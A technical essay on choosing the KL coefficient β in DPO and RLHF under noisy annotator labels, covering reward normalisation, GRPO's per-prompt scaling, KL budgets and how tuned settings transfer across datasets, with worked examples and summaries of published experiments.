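Assume that the two groups of annotators have the same utilities, that their errors differ only in scale, and that each pair has unlimited labels. The developer wants the same policy as before, so λ = β·s must stay the same when the noise scale rises from s to s′. The new coefficient is therefore

β′ = β · s/s′.

If a pair has a utility gap of 2, careful annotators with s = 1 produce log-odds of 2, so the log-ratio margin at β = 0.1 is 20. Careless annotators with s′ = 2 produce log-odds of 1, which reduces the margin to 10 at the same β. Halving β to β′ = 0.05 restores the margin to 20. The same adjustment applies to the KL coefficient in RLHF.

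The developer needs only the ratio s/s′ and can estimate it from comparisons if both groups label some of the same pairs. Under plain SGD, the learning rate should double when β halves, to offset the smaller gradient that Kruzhilov measured.

### Raising beta to limit the damage from errors

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a β of 0.2 for noisy data, twice its default. The argument for this depends on labels being limited. Suppose annotators like two responses equally, but a hundred labels split 55 to 45, a typical chance deviation. DPO fits log-odds of 0.2 where the true value is 0. At β = 0.1 the margin is 2, so training multiplies the odds of the response with 55 votes by 7.4. The factor is 2.7 at β = 0.2 and 55 at β = 0.05.

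Dividing by a smaller β enlarges sampling errors along with real preferences. The rescaling rule restores the margins that careful annotators would have produced, but halving β also doubles the errors in those margins.

### How many labels it takes

A rough model can combine the rescaling rule, which concerns the policy that unlimited labels would produce, with the case for caution, which concerns the errors in a limited sample. Suppose the utility gaps in a dataset are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and n labels bear on each pair. For fairly close pairs, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 2/√n. Multiplying by s gives an error of 2s/√n in units of utility.

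Part of any large estimated gap is luck, so the best guess at the real gap is smaller than the estimate. With these bell curves, it is smaller by a factor of 1 + 4s²/n. The developer should base the policy on the best guesses, and DPO reaches that policy when

β = (λ/s) · (1 + 4s²/n) = λ/s + 4λs/n.

The term λ/s falls as annotators get noisier, and the term 4λs/n rises. The table gives the best β for λ = 0.1.

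| Labels per pair | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

Noisier labels should be met with a smaller β when n is greater than 4s² and a larger β when n is less than 4s². At n = 4s², the sampling errors are as large as the typical real gap. Doubling β for noisy data therefore makes sense for a small dataset but not for a large one, and a developer who then collects more labels from the same careless annotators should lower β again.

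In practice n is hard to know. Most pairs have one label, but a network also learns about a pair from similar pairs, so n stands for all the labels that bear on that pair. This number probably varies a lot within a dataset. With s = 4, a topic with the equivalent of 10 labels per pair needs a β of 0.19, and a topic with the equivalent of 100 needs 0.04. A single β for the whole dataset is then too low for the first topic or too high for the second.

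### Experiments from 2024

Two papers from 2024 varied β together with data quality, mostly on models that are small by current standards. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with human preferences. They call the original pairs "low gap" because the two responses are usually similar. They made a "high gap" version by keeping each preferred response and replacing the rejected one with text from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

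They trained for one epoch and measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answer better than the dataset's preferred response. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap pairs, raising β tended to help.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label noise, because the substitution also changed the utility gap and the source of the rejected text. No annotator judged the high-gap pairs, where the dataset's response wins by construction. Human labels on similar responses are noisy, and those pairs did better with the smaller β, which is consistent with the rescaling rule. Wu and colleagues suggest that a low β leads to overfitting on the high-gap pairs. If so, a larger β was useful where the labels had hardly any noise.

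Their method adjusts β for each batch of training pairs:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α·(M̄ − M₀)].

Here β₀ is normally 0.1, M̄ is the batch average of β₀Δ, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets how strongly β responds. With α = 0.6, a batch whose average is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13.

With ideal data, βΔ equals the utility gap divided by s, so the rule responds to the ratio of preference strength to noise. It doesn't distinguish a high ratio that comes from careful annotators from one that comes from responses that differ a lot in quality. Under β = λ/s, careful annotators justify a larger β, but a large difference in quality doesn't change β. Early in training, Δ mainly reflects how much the model has learned.

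On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with the batch rule, and 57.1% when the method also filtered out about a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual values of β₀Δ. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the batch rule alone added less than one point. Setting β separately for each pair by the same formula did badly, scoring 16.8% on a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, compared with 29.2% for ordinary DPO and 34.9% for the batch rule. Averaging over 64 random pairs removes most of the variation between them, so the batch rule probably keeps β close to 0.1, which makes it doubtful that the gains came from matching β to label noise.

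The other paper, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), found that the best β fell as noise increased in the reference model's fine-tuning data. The preference pairs and their labels were unchanged. On IMDB film reviews, with a reference model fine-tuned entirely on poor text, β = 0.01 worked better than 0.1. On Anthropic HH, the best β fell as the share of rejected responses in the reference model's fine-tuning data grew.

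This result concerns λ, because the annotators' noise scale s never changed. A developer has less reason to stay close to a bad starting model, so a lower penalty is appropriate no matter how carefully the annotators judge.

The paper also reports results with preference labels reversed at random. With 40% reversed, lowering β did not restore clean-label performance. For close pairs, reversing a fraction ε of labels multiplies the log-odds by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.2 here. A fivefold cut in β would restore those margins but would also increase sampling errors fivefold. Offsetting that increase would take 25 times as many labels.

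The number of labels needed grows faster and faster as the noise rate ε approaches 50%. It is about 6 times the noise-free number at 30% and 100 times at 45%. This fits the pattern in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), where each extra 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%.

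### Later sweeps of beta

One more recent result strongly favours a larger β. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) used DPO to train a model on pairs it had judged itself, with β ranging from 0.1 to 5. The model solved 5.1% of problems on the first attempt at β = 0.1 and 13.6% at β = 5, the best run, though simple fine-tuning still did better. The paper suggests that the self-judgements were noisy, which is plausible. But the sweep covered only self-judged pairs, so it doesn't show that cleaner labels would have favoured a smaller β.

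A large β can also help for reasons unrelated to label noise. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that a higher β made DPO more stable and often allowed a higher learning rate, but seemed to lower the best accuracy the model reached. A developer whose training runs keep collapsing may therefore prefer a high β even with accurate labels.

A direct test would keep the responses and utilities fixed, vary s, and sweep β at several dataset sizes. None of these experiments did this. If the rough model above is right, the best β would fall as s increases in the large datasets and rise in the small ones.

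### A different beta for each pair

If s varies between pairs, so does β = λ/s. Any method that sets β pair by pair therefore contains an implicit model of noise.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, set each β before training. Three language models rate how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The formula is

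β = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence.

A serious factual error with a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a β of 0.22, while a style difference with a magnitude of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5 gets a β of 0.06.

Confidence fits the formula β = λ/s, because a reliable label implies a small s and so a large β, but magnitude doesn't, because it describes the utility gap. He and colleagues include magnitude to give important pairs more influence. It does so at first, since a pair with β = 0.3 starts with ten times the gradient of a pair with β = 0.03. Adam would cancel a change in β that applied to every pair, but it preserves differences between pairs in the same batch.

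The advantage reverses once the margins reach about 10, after which the pair with the larger β has the weaker gradient. With unlimited labels, that pair would end with the smaller margin. If annotators picked the better response 88% of the time in both pairs, the final margins would be 6.7 for the important pair and 67 for the trivial one.

He and colleagues trained on 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the three models on which they report the method's default version.

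| Model | Random β for each pair | SP²DPO, default version | DPO, best of three fixed βs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.45% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.35% | 41.02% | 41.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.80% |

The ratings did better than random values but no better than a single tuned β. Other versions beat tuned DPO by 0.1 points on Qwen and 1.1 on Gemma, though He and colleagues picked those versions by their scores on the same benchmark.

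SP²DPO gets separate ratings of noise and preference strength from an outside source, which comparisons alone can't provide, and then multiplies them together. A large difference with a doubtful label can therefore get the same β as a small difference with a certain label.

MixDPO, by Imai and colleagues, learns a distribution of β from the comparisons while training the language model. It treats β as a new random draw from this distribution for each comparison, so the predicted probability is the average of σ(βΔ) over the distribution. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so doubling every β and halving every Δ leaves it unchanged. MixDPO can therefore learn only the ratio of preference strength to noise. The same is true of methods that learn a noise scale for each prompt together with the margins.

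In principle, the relative spread of β is easier to learn, because mixing careful and careless labels changes how log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. Preference datasets rarely contain such chains, so in practice the estimate depends heavily on how the network generalises.

Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of β as a measure of how much preference strength varies within a dataset. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets designed to capture diverse values. But the average β was also lower on Anthropic HH, which could partly explain the lower variance, since halving every β cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the relative spread. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a safer measure.

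On PRISM, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, ordinary DPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 51% of the time. MixDPO beat it 60% of the time with a log-normal distribution for β and 62% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic HH, the win rates were 69% for ordinary DPO, 72% for the log-normal version and 58% for the gamma version. The gamma result is surprising because Imai and colleagues expect MixDPO to behave like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform. A drop in average β may have caused it by letting the model move further from the reference policy. Imai and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for ordinary DPO, so the gains on PRISM may come partly from a better average β.

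*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β for each pair by checking how a slight change in β affects the model's relative preference for the two responses. The check uses only the trained and reference models' probabilities, so it can detect when the trained model is confused about a pair but not whether the annotators were.

### Losses for reversed labels

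Accidental label reversals shrink large reward gaps by a larger factor than small ones, so no single change in β can correct the shrinkage for every gap. With s = 1 and 10% of labels reversed, restoring the margin would require dividing β by 1.3 for a utility gap of 1 and by almost 2 for a gap of 4.

Two variants of DPO use an assumed reversal rate ε instead. Write ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary loss −log σ(βΔ). Conservative DPO treats each label as partly wrong:

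(1 − ε)·ℓ(Δ) + ε·ℓ(−Δ).

Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the second term and rescales:

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(Δ) − ε·ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

The ℓ(−Δ) terms in robust DPO cancel when averaged over random reversals, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given. Conservative DPO is biased because its loss pulls the fit towards 50% when the reversals have already pulled the recorded percentages that way. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives the conservative loss as an upper bound on the correct loss for reversed labels and also notes this bias. The table shows the value of βΔ that each loss would reach with unlimited labels if 10% of them were reversed.

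| Utility gap (s = 1) | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.44 | 4.00 |

With one label per pair, conservative DPO is better because it works like label smoothing and keeps the margin finite. Robust DPO keeps increasing the margin, and its gradient never falls to zero, even when the label is wrong. Choosing between them is like choosing β, because robust DPO is right when labels are unlimited, while conservative DPO limits the damage when they are scarce.

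Neither loss accounts for ordinary judgement noise, so even after correcting perfectly for reversals, the developer has to choose β without knowing s.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* compared these losses on Anthropic HH with β fixed at 0.1. It also tested its own method, Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model assigns a low probability. At the default setting, a label with a probability of 20% gets a quarter of the weight of one with a probability of 80%. Accuracy here is how often the model's implied rewards rank held-out pairs correctly.

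| Method | Accuracy, no added reversals | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, no added reversals | Win rate, 40% reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best in every column, but its win rate was five points higher with 40% of labels reversed than with none. Extra label noise shouldn't improve a model, so gaps of this size may be partly chance or a sign that β = 0.1 didn't suit the original data.

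Conservative DPO also did worse than ordinary DPO in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). On a planning task with 10% of labels reversed, it won 73% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, while ordinary DPO won 83%. With 30% reversed, the figures were 71% and 80%. Conservative DPO produces smaller margins at any given β, so a lower β might have closed part of the gap.

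Both corrections assume that labels are reversed at random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested random reversals as well as reversals that depended on length and favoured shorter responses. Its method, which does not model noise explicitly, ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the specialised losses under both kinds of reversal. A developer whose annotators consistently favour short answers can't remove that bias by setting ε, and lowering β would make the model follow it more closely.

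## Does normalising rewards or targeting a KL value remove the problem?

RLHF developers often rescale rewards to a standard size before setting β, or decide how far the model should move and adjust β until it does. Both methods cancel a noise scale s that is uniform across the data, so careful and careless annotators lead to the same policy. But under either method, λ, the penalty in units of utility, depends on how much the reference policy's responses differ in quality.

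### What developers do

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used both methods on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They shifted and scaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses from the reference policy. This kept the scale consistent when they retrained the reward model, which they did 19 times in some runs. In some experiments they also adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL, because runs that differed only in their random seed could end with quite different KLs at the same β.

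In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) only subtracted a constant from the rewards so that human-written summaries scored zero on average. This changes neither the optimal policy nor the spread of the rewards. They chose β, which was 0.02 in most runs, "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL they considered reasonable.

Fixed normalisation is still in use. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained Llama models with the open-source library OpenRLHF. They ran the starting model on all the training prompts, recorded the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, and used these to normalise the scores throughout training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also freezes the starting model's reward statistics, on the grounds that statistics from the changing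 model fluctuate too much early in training.

Some recipes have no KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two from 2025, both for training models to reason. Without the penalty, there is no β to misjudge, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant changes only the size of the updates. At least one of the two used rule-based rewards, which don't inherit an unknown scale from annotators.

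### Why dividing by the spread cancels the noise scale

With ideal data, the learned reward is u/s plus a constant. Its standard deviation is therefore the standard deviation of u divided by s, and

r/sd(r) = (u/s)/(sd(u)/s) = u/sd(u),

apart from the constant.

In the two-response example, the careful annotators' rewards differ by 2 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the careless annotators' rewards differ by 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each set of rewards by its standard deviation makes both gaps 2, so at β = 0.5 both models write A 98% of the time.

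Since normalised rewards measure utility in units of sd(u), the effective coefficient becomes

λ = β · sd(u).

It no longer contains s, but a developer who doesn't know the units of utility doesn't know sd(u) either.

### Dependence on the reference policy's responses

If A were better by only 0.02 units instead of 2, the normalised gap would still be 2, and the model would still learn to write A 98% of the time, even though the difference would hardly matter to anyone. With raw rewards from the careful annotators, A's share would rise only from 50% to 51%.

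The effect of normalisation also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference policy writes A only 1% of the time and A is again better by 2 units, the rewards have a standard deviation of just 0.2, because nearly all the responses are B. Normalisation increases the gap from 2 to 10. At β = 0.5 the trained model then writes A practically every time, whereas training on the careful annotators' raw rewards would have raised A to 36%. Normalisation has lowered the effective coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1, although neither β nor the annotators changed.

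Normalising across many prompts also counts differences between the prompts' average rewards. Comparisons within a prompt don't determine these differences, and they have no effect on the optimal policy, but they add to the overall spread. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the averages have a standard deviation of 3, the overall standard deviation is 3.2. Dividing by it makes the KL penalty 3.2 times as strong as dividing by the spread within prompts, which a developer could compute from the same samples.

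This may be part of why normalised reward models can give different KLs at the same β. Tamber and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with two that they had hardened against manipulation. At both β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, the KL per token tended to be highest with the ordinary model and lowest with the most heavily hardened one. They attribute this to the hardened models being more difficult to exploit. That is plausible, but a different split between variation within prompts and between prompts would have a similar effect.

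### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The spread of rewards within prompts also affects how fast a model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit scales as the average reward variance within prompts, under the starting policy, to the power −1/3. Doubling s with raw rewards cuts this variance to a quarter, which raises the limit by about 60% if nothing else changes.

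Their main experiment used an existing reward model in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the "ground truth" reward. They trained five reward models on its choices and made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing any ranking. They then put them all on a common scale and used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward used for training | Variance within prompts | Ranking accuracy on the starting model's responses |
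| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| Learned, highest variance | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned, lowest variance | 0.314 | 59% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the ground-truth score much more slowly than training on the less accurate learned rewards. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward even worked better than training on the ground truth. Across the runs, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the starting model's responses correlated at −0.28. There were only a handful of runs, and the compressed reward probably accounts for much of the negative correlation.

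High variance did not help in the long run if the reward was inaccurate. With the learned rewards, the ground-truth score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The experiment also shows that two rewards can have the same scale and identical rankings without being interchangeable, since the rewards in the first two rows of the table differ in variance by a factor of 2.3.

### Errors in the reward model

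Errors in the fitted rewards also widen their spread. In the rough model used earlier to compare small and large values of β, real utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and n labels bear on each pair. With s = 4 and n = 10, the real gaps contribute a standard deviation of 0.25 to the fitted gaps and sampling errors contribute 0.63, for a combined standard deviation of 0.68.

Dividing by 0.68 instead of 0.25 leaves the fitted gaps at 37% of the size they would have if errors had not widened the spread. That is some protection against noise, but too little. Most of a fitted gap is luck here, and the best guess at the real gap is only 14% of the fitted one. A larger β has to supply the rest. Working this through for any s and n gives the best coefficient for normalised gaps:

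β = λ · √(1 + 4s²/n).

The table shows the result for λ = 0.1.

| Labels per pair | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With normalised rewards, the best β never falls as annotators become noisier, whereas with raw rewards it could rise or fall depending on the number of labels. Normalising also reduces how much the best β varies across the table, from a factor of 25 to about 5. So a developer who normalises rewards and buys noisier labels should either keep β the same or raise it.

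The danger is greatest when the labels contain no information. If annotators click at random and each pair has 10,000 labels, the fitted reward gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.02. At β = 0.1, a model trained on the raw rewards hardly changes. Normalisation multiplies these gaps by 50, and the model then changes as much as it would for real preferences.

### Whitening on each batch

A training program can also recompute the mean and standard deviation of the rewards on every batch instead of fixing them. Subtracting the batch mean is harmless, but dividing by the batch standard deviation changes the effective KL coefficient. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this coefficient, in the original reward units, is β times the current standard deviation, which drifts as the policy changes. They recommend reporting the spread of rewards during training.

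In the two-response example with careful annotators and β = 0.5, the drift looks like this:

| Current probability of A | Standard deviation of reward | KL coefficient in original units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 98% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The penalty weakens just as the model moves away from the reference policy. If every prompt in the batch were like this one, training would stop only where

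1/√(p(1 − p)) = β · log(p/(1 − p)),

with p the probability of A. For β below about 1.5 the left side is larger at every p, so the model ends up writing A every time. With the statistics frozen at the start, β = 0.5 would have stopped it at 98%.

Real batches mix many prompts, and the differences in average reward between them keep the spread from collapsing like this. The shape of the reward distribution also matters. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed, the optimal policy shifts the distribution without narrowing it, so at the optimum whitening gives the same coefficient as frozen statistics. Language models probably fall between these two cases, since training usually makes their responses less varied.

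None of this applies if the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing, because the division then rescales both equally and changes only the size of the update. Tamber and colleagues also divide by batch statistics after the fixed normalisation, so their β sets a constant trade-off between reward and KL during a run only if they subtract the penalty before that division.

### Dividing by each prompt's own spread

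Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, normalises rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses to the prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. GRPO normally applies the KL penalty separately, without dividing it by the standard deviation.

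*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also describes GRPO's division as a change in the KL coefficient, but its formula divides the coefficient by the standard deviation. As with whitening, the coefficient should instead be multiplied by the standard deviation. Correcting β with this formula would move it in the wrong direction.

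Because each prompt has its own divisor, GRPO cancels a noise scale that varies between prompts, which no single β can do with raw rewards. For the sky and tax questions, the utility gaps are 2 and 4, but the learned gaps are 2 and 1. If the reference policy writes both answers to each question equally often, GRPO makes both gaps 2 at the start of training. The better tax answer should get twice as strong a push as the better sky answer, but it gets half as strong a push with raw rewards and an equal one with GRPO. GRPO therefore removes the real difference in importance along with the difference in noise.

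The effect is most extreme in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the reward difference. A gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 10. According to *AutoRule* (2025), OpenRLHF adds 0.000000001 to the standard deviation, which prevents division by zero but still lets a negligible difference count as much as a large one.

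*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO also changes the form of the optimal policy, which no longer combines rewards with the reference policy by the usual exponential rule. Probabilities calculated from that rule, such as the 98% in the two-response example, are therefore only a rough guide to what GRPO would produce.

### The case for dropping the division

Most of the criticism of GRPO's division concerns tasks with right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, dividing by this standard deviation makes training maximise 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. An improvement of one percentage point then counts about five times as much on a problem the model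 solves 1% or 99% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that leaves out the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that dividing by a very small spread can make the gradients unstable. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division rescales the bias that comes from judging a prompt by a small group of responses, but doesn't remove it.

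*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that the division also changed where training settled. On a task with a bonus for varied answers, it shifted the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and the shift varied irregularly with group size. Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted values. None of the paper's methods use the division.

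A developer who drops the division should also reconsider β. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when only one response in the group is correct, dropping the division shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of 8, and by up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. If β is unchanged, the penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward by the same factor. The balance between reward and penalty can matter a good deal. When *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) amplified the reward signal but not the penalty, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while weakening the signal left training stuck at a much lower reward.

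The case for dropping GRPO's division is weaker for learned rewards. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 by definition, but the size of a learned reward depends on s, and dropping the division brings that dependence back. Dividing the rewards for all prompts by one fixed number computed from the starting model, and subtracting only the mean within each group, avoids most of the problems with GRPO's division and still cancels a common s, but it doesn't correct for noise that varies between prompts.

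### Choosing a KL value instead of β

A KL budget is the maximum KL divergence a developer allows a run to reach. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that penalising KL with a suitable β leads to the same policy as limiting it.

Ziegler and colleagues searched for that β during training. After each batch, their controller computes the relative error

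e = (measured KL − target KL)/target KL,

limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e. With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 8.8, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. No single batch can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. Their style experiments ran for about 2,000 batches, which is ample time to correct a poor starting value. At the start of a run the KL is zero, so β falls by 2% per batch until the model catches up.

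The target β can also be estimated in advance. From the formula for the optimal policy, its KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = E*[r]/β − log Z,

where E* is the average under the optimal policy and Z is the normalising constant in that formula. Write m and V for the mean and variance of the reward under the reference policy on one prompt. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, expanding the exponential gives E*[r] ≈ m + V/β and log Z ≈ m/β + V/(2β²). The terms with m cancel, which leaves

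KL ≈ V/(2β²), and therefore β ≈ sd(r)/√(2·budget).

The formula is exact if rewards follow a bell curve. For the two-response example with careful annotators, V is 1, and the approximation holds only for small changes:

| β | KL from the approximation (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0196 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

At β = 0.5 the estimate is more than three times too large. It exceeds 0.69 nats, the maximum possible with two equally likely responses.

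A KL budget cancels a common noise scale even when the approximation fails, because the exact KL depends on the rewards only through r/β. With a budget of 0.33 nats, training requires β = 1 for the careful annotators' rewards and β = 0.5 for the careless ones', and both models write A 88% of the time. A budget also corrects for differences in reward spread that remain after normalisation across prompts. For the two perfectly accurate rewards that Razin and colleagues tested, the approximation gives KLs that differ by a factor of 2.3 at the same β. Equalising them would require a β about 1.5 times as large for the uncompressed reward.

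### How large should the budget be?

If utilities follow a bell curve, spending a budget of K nats raises average utility by sd(u)·√(2K). The implied penalty is

λ = sd(u)/√(2K),

which is also the extra utility that the next nat would bring. Suppose the budget is 2 nats. When sd(u) is 1, the model gains 2 units of utility and λ is 0.5. On a task where all the responses are about equally good and sd(u) is 0.1, it moves just as far for a gain of 0.2, and λ is 0.05. A developer who wanted λ = 0.5 on that task should have allowed only 0.02 nats, a hundredth of the budget.

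Setting a KL budget K therefore moves the problem of unknown units from choosing β to choosing K. Whether another nat of KL is worthwhile depends on how much people value the improvement, which KL does not measure.

An average KL target also doesn't control how the KL is divided between prompts. With raw rewards and β = 0.5, the model in the earlier example has a KL of 0.60 nats on the sky question and 0.33 on the tax question. A policy with λ = 1 on both questions would have 0.33 on sky and 0.60 on tax. Both policies average 0.47 nats, so either would meet a controller's target of 0.47.

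The KL budget should also depend on the quality of the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that training with more accurate reward models typically reached a given ground-truth reward with less KL. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge preferred the models trained with hardened rewards, even though these had moved less. A shared KL target could have pushed them further than necessary or stopped the others earlier. A small budget can't correct a bad reward. If a reward model favours confident mistakes, a small budget reduces how many the trained model writes, but training still moves the model towards them.

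*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) concludes that the useful KL budget varies with model size. It reports that training with a KL penalty stayed stable on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model while using only a small amount of KL.

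## Do tuned coefficients carry over to other datasets and models?

Suppose a developer has found that β = 0.1 works best for DPO on one preference dataset and now wants to train on another. On a typical pair, annotators pick the better response 73% of the time in the first dataset (log-odds of 0.99) and 65% of the time in the second (log-odds of 0.62).

The second group of annotators may be noisier. Their noise scale would then be 1.6 times as large, and with plentiful labels the rescaling rule would lower β to about 0.062. Or they may judge just as carefully but have pairs that are closer in quality, in which case the noise scale hasn't changed and β should stay at 0.1. Either would produce the same 65%, so the developer can't choose between 0.1 and 0.062 from the two datasets, however large they are.

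### Asking both groups about the same pairs

The developer could settle much of this by having both groups label some of the same pairs. Suppose 40 annotators from each group judge ten typical pairs from the first dataset, which gives 400 labels per group. The first group again picks the better response 73% of the time. The second group's result then determines the new β:

| Second group picks the better response | Its noise scale relative to the first group's | New β |
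| --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 69% | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 65% | 1.6 | 0.062 |

With 400 labels in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 3 percentage points, so the comparison would usually distinguish 65% from 73%, but not 69% from 73%.

This test assumes that both groups have the same utilities, and it compares people rather than questions. Both groups will score 73% on the first dataset's pairs and 65% on the second's whether the second dataset's questions are harder to judge or its pairs are closer in quality, so the developer still couldn't tell whether to lower β.

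### Swapping the preference dataset

Experiments on transfer usually leave out annotators and measure how well a setting tuned on one dataset or model works on another. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, using Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO at every combination of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They ran these nine settings on about 259,000 comparisons from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, and again on 60,000 from UltraFeedback.

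They tested every model on eleven benchmarks: four chat tests scored by an AI judge and seven tests of particular skills such as mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. They measure how bad a choice is by its regret, which is 0 for the best of the nine settings and 1 for the worst. The table gives each best setting as a learning rate in millionths followed by β.

| Model size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret from using Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret from using UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
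| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other.

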